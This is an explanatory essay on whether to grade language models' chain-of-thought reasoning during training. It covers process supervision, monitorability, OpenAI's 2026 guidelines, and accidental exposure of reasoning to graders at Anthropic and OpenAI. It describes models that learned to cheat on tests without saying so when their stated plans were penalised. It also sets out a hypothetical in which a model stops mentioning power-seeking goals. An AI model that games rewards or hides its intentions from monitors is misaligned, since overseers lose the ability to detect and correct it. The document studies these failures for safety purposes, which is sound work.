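When OpenAI announced the results of *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023, it recommended step rewards for safety as well as accuracy. It argued that step rewards encourage a model to follow a process that people have approved, while outcome supervision may reward an unaligned process and is harder to scrutinize. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which is known as an alignment tax. OpenAI reported that the tax was negative in mathematics, because the step grader also picked correct solutions more often, and it hoped this would lead others to adopt the method. It added that nobody knew how well the results would carry over to other fields.

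The announcement clearly favors grading reasoning for correctness, but its stated goal of reasoning "endorsed by humans" is broader than correctness. Few people would endorse the sentence "I will read the answer key", although it contains no mathematical error. By that standard, penalizing stated plans to cheat also trains endorsed reasoning.

Bowen Baker, a contributor to the 2023 work, is the first author of the 2025 paper in which a model trained with such a penalty learned to cheat without saying so. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers generally credit process supervision with safety and interpretability benefits, regardless of its effect on performance. They say their own results make this picture "more complicated", and they advise keeping some outcome supervision so that models can reason freely. They also suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability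 tax", by deploying slightly weaker models or spending more on computation, to keep the reasoning informative.

Developers have several reasons to grade the chain of thought. A company that shows it to users has to make it comply with its usage policies, and a model asked about a dangerous chemical may write down forbidden details before it decides to refuse. Shorter reasoning is also cheaper. Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model summarize the reasoning for users, so that the summary complies with the policies and the original can stay ungraded. They think there may be no similar workaround when a developer grades the reasoning to make the model more capable or better behaved.

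The developers warn against strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought, but they neither forbid nor exempt correctness grading. They use "process-based supervision" for both step rewards and their own penalty. Read literally, the warning applies equally to a grader that rejects a wrong sum and one that rejects a plan to skip the tests, though their experiment tested only the second kind.

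Korbak and colleagues don't separate the two either. In their position paper, they warn about rewarding reasoning for valid steps as well as for style. Baker was a senior author of the paper, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had both worked on the 2023 announcement, endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If process supervision made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, the developer might reasonably accept that.

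This approach would permit a harmless grader that rewards correct reasoning steps, but it might also permit one that penalizes stated intentions to cheat, if the benefits were large enough. Korbak and colleagues are wary of stricter approaches. They say that shaping the reasoning directly might make models much better aligned, though they are far from sure, and they warn that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning as it is now could rule out such methods.

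### The guideline of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term model is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to assess risk. OpenAI calls its current guidelines initial and expects to revise them.

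According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. Another is that developers should tune their graders to penalize models that exploit or hack their test environments. A developer who followed both would penalize cheating based on actions and outputs, and leave monitors to check the reasoning.

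As reported, the guideline has no exemption for rewarding correct steps. A process reward model that scored steps in the chain of thought would violate it, as would a penalty on stated plans. A proof checker that graded each step there would also violate it, even though its grades can't depend on what a plan means. The guideline would still allow the arrangement in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because the graders read the final response and not the thinking before it. A developer who wanted to reward steps could therefore have the model write its derivation in the answer and grade it there.

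Training can also affect a model's reasoning in ways the guideline doesn't cover. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples, could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. A program can also penalize length by counting words without reading them, and stating a plan would still lower the model's reward because it adds words.

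Human feedback can also put pressure on the reasoning. If users see a summary of the reasoning and then choose between two responses, the summary may affect which response training rewards. Even fixing the training environments could have a small effect, because developers fix the hacks that a monitor flags, while training can still reinforce hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. Baker and colleagues had not found evidence of this last effect, but they considered it possible because they had used flagged attempts to fix environments during frontier training.

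OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The document's example of a more monitorable model is one whose chain of thought states its intention to cheat.

### Why a blanket rule is easier to enforce

To enforce a rule about whether graders may see the reasoning, a developer only has to check whether the reasoning is in the grader's input. If the rule exempted correctness graders, the developer would have to judge whether each one scores only correctness. The grader's name or prompt would not be enough to tell, because a stated plan to cheat may still affect the score from a language model told to judge only the mathematics.

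*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes taking random attempts, changing only the chain of thought, and checking whether the reward changes. Under a blanket rule against grading reasoning, any change larger than the grader's ordinary randomness is a violation. If the rule exempts correctness graders, whose scores are supposed to change when the reasoning changes, the developer would have to work out which changes were legitimate by running the deletion test on each grader.

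The deletion test can take a lot of grading. Suppose a grader's scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and deleting a stated plan raises the average score by 0.01. The difference between two gradings then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the developer would need about 3,200 pairs of gradings for the effect to reach twice its standard error. The developer would also have to work out which sentences to delete. Removing the reasoning before it reaches any grader avoids both problems, but the developer loses whatever a sound correctness grader would have contributed.

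The way the work is organized also favors a simple rule. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, were building training environments in parallel, that any group could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. With an exemption, each group would have to judge whether its grader scored only correctness.

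### The accidents at Anthropic

Developers can easily break even a rule about access by accident. Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, the same technical error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

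Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such errors in a couple of weeks. It suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have been enough if the reader knew what to look for. The table gives the chances of catching an error by reading samples, assuming that the samples are independent and the reader recognizes every exposed one. It includes OpenAI's accident, described below.

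| Case | Share of training exposed | Chance that 100 samples include an exposed one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% at most | 1% | About 30,000 |

Detecting the small error would require an automated check. Redwood thinks the error could still have affected the model's behavior because it came so late in training, and suggests focusing some checks on such influential periods.

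Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks for a model of this capability, but says the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood Research notes in Anthropic's defense that the company's case for the model's safety did not depend much on a monitorable chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood worries more that a developer can unintentionally train on any evaluation, and may then trust a result that is no longer valid.

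### OpenAI's accident and the review of its evidence

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect when reasoning was graded, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader with access to the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts, including reasoning and actions). OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which published a review.

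OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores the affected graders gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

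Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence, because it rules out a large and obvious effect that would have been plausible beforehand. The reviewer estimates that it removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect.

The comparison of graders has limited precision. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, as Redwood thinks plausible, the comparison could miss an additional 1% disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood wanted to see the average difference in reward between the two kinds of grader, divided by the standard deviation of the reward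 during training, which would show how much of the training signal came from access to the reasoning.

A small effect could still matter in a long training run. In Redwood's hypothetical, the model mentions power-seeking goals in its reasoning in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The model gradually stops mentioning the goals, but nothing else in its reasoning changes, so its monitorability score stays the same.

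Redwood's review mistakenly gives the share of all trajectories involved as 1.5e-4, or 150 in a million. Multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% gives 1.5e-5, or 15 in a million. The printed figure would be right if the model mentioned such goals in 1% of the affected trajectories rather than 0.1%, and a footnote to the review does use 1% in a related calculation. There, Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which up to 1.5 billion could have been affected. Using 0.1% lowers that upper limit to 150 million.

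The tenfold difference matters because Redwood's main argument is about scale. Redwood thinks it plausible that OpenAI's training was so large that even 1.5e-4 of it would exceed the training in almost all research on how quickly monitorability declines. At 1.5e-5 this is less certain, though the amount is still not trivial. For comparison, a research run with 500 updates, each using 128 attempts of 2,000 tokens, would use 128 million tokens. OpenAI knows how large its training was but treats this as commercially sensitive.

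Redwood also assumes that a weak influence on the reward acts like a stronger influence on proportionally fewer trajectories, and says it knows of no strong evidence against this. The assumption could understate the pressure if the algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, because even a small penalty then has a large effect when the other attempts all receive the same reward.

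OpenAI tried to address the question of scale by testing different amounts of pressure on the reasoning. The pressure did not substantially change the properties under study, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties. But training may change different properties at different speeds, and Redwood would like to see similar experiments on rare mentions of misaligned tendencies.

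OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the hypothetical unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that the model never wrote such things. The reviewer puts the chance that the training made the models suppress such concerning statements at about 3%. Even if it did, the models' reasoning would probably reveal a plan for a damaging action. The main loss would be early evidence of bad goals, and later models trained on these models' outputs could inherit the problem.

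How reassuring this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds OpenAI's case very reasonable if the missing information supports it, but not at all convincing if OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure readers. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions after seeing an early version of the review.

Neither Redwood post says whether the graders that were accidentally shown the reasoning were scoring correctness, overall quality or something else, so these accidents don't show whether grading correctness is safer. Redwood also cautions company staff and outside activists against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the reasoning. It thinks training on earlier models' outputs and spillover from rewarding the output could plausibly have affected OpenAI's models more than the accident did.

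### Arguments for grading the reasoning anyway

Supporters of step rewards see a danger in grading results alone. Baker and colleagues cite the research organization Ought, which called for prioritizing process-based supervision over optimizing only for outcomes, to prevent catastrophic failures. Korbak and colleagues note that process supervision could also help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If nobody can tell whether a long research plan will work, a developer may have little to reward except the quality of the argument for it. A blanket rule against grading reasoning makes this harder, though the developer can still ask for the argument in the final response and grade it there.

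The safety case for step rewards also supports an objection to mixing them with outcome rewards. If a model earns reward only for approved steps, a copied answer earns nothing in itself. Adding an outcome reward means the copied answer earns reward again, while the step grader still shapes what the model writes about it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the model could earn reward by cheating to pass the tests, and the monitor rewarded it for not mentioning the cheating. Someone who makes this objection would remove the outcome reward, whereas Baker and colleagues would rather remove the pressure on the reasoning.

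The objection is weaker against a grader that checks only whether steps are correct. Combined with an outcome reward, such a grader can score open and silent cheating equally, and a strict one rewards both less than honest work. Removing the outcome reward creates another problem. Tiwari and colleagues found that a model trained only on step scores learned to answer every problem with the same empty sentence.

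A different argument for shaping the reasoning comes from character training, in which a developer trains a model to act as a consistent persona with good values. Some chains of thought read like the assistant thinking aloud, while others read more like a detached planner working out what the assistant ought to say. If training strengthens whatever motives led to a good action, good actions that follow from the assistant's reasoning should strengthen its values, but those that follow from the planner's reasoning might only strengthen the model's ability to predict what a well-behaved assistant would do. On this view, the reasoning and the output should come from the same character, and the developer may have to train the reasoning to achieve that.

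The argument is speculative, and models with planner-like reasoning can have fairly stable characters. It also conflicts with monitorability more directly than the case for correctness grading does. A trustworthy assistant would not write that it plans to read the answer key, so a grader that rewarded staying in character would penalize that sentence even if the model still read the key. A developer could instead train the character only on outputs and hope that it carries over to the reasoning. If it did, the reasoning might change about as much as if a grader had scored it.

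Something similar may already happen at Anthropic. One of the people who wrote Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's accidents guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their thinking in the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training. He does not think the accidents are the main cause. He expects training on the outputs to affect the reasoning as well, because Claude models do not distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. A rule that only kept graders from reading the chain of thought would not prevent that effect.
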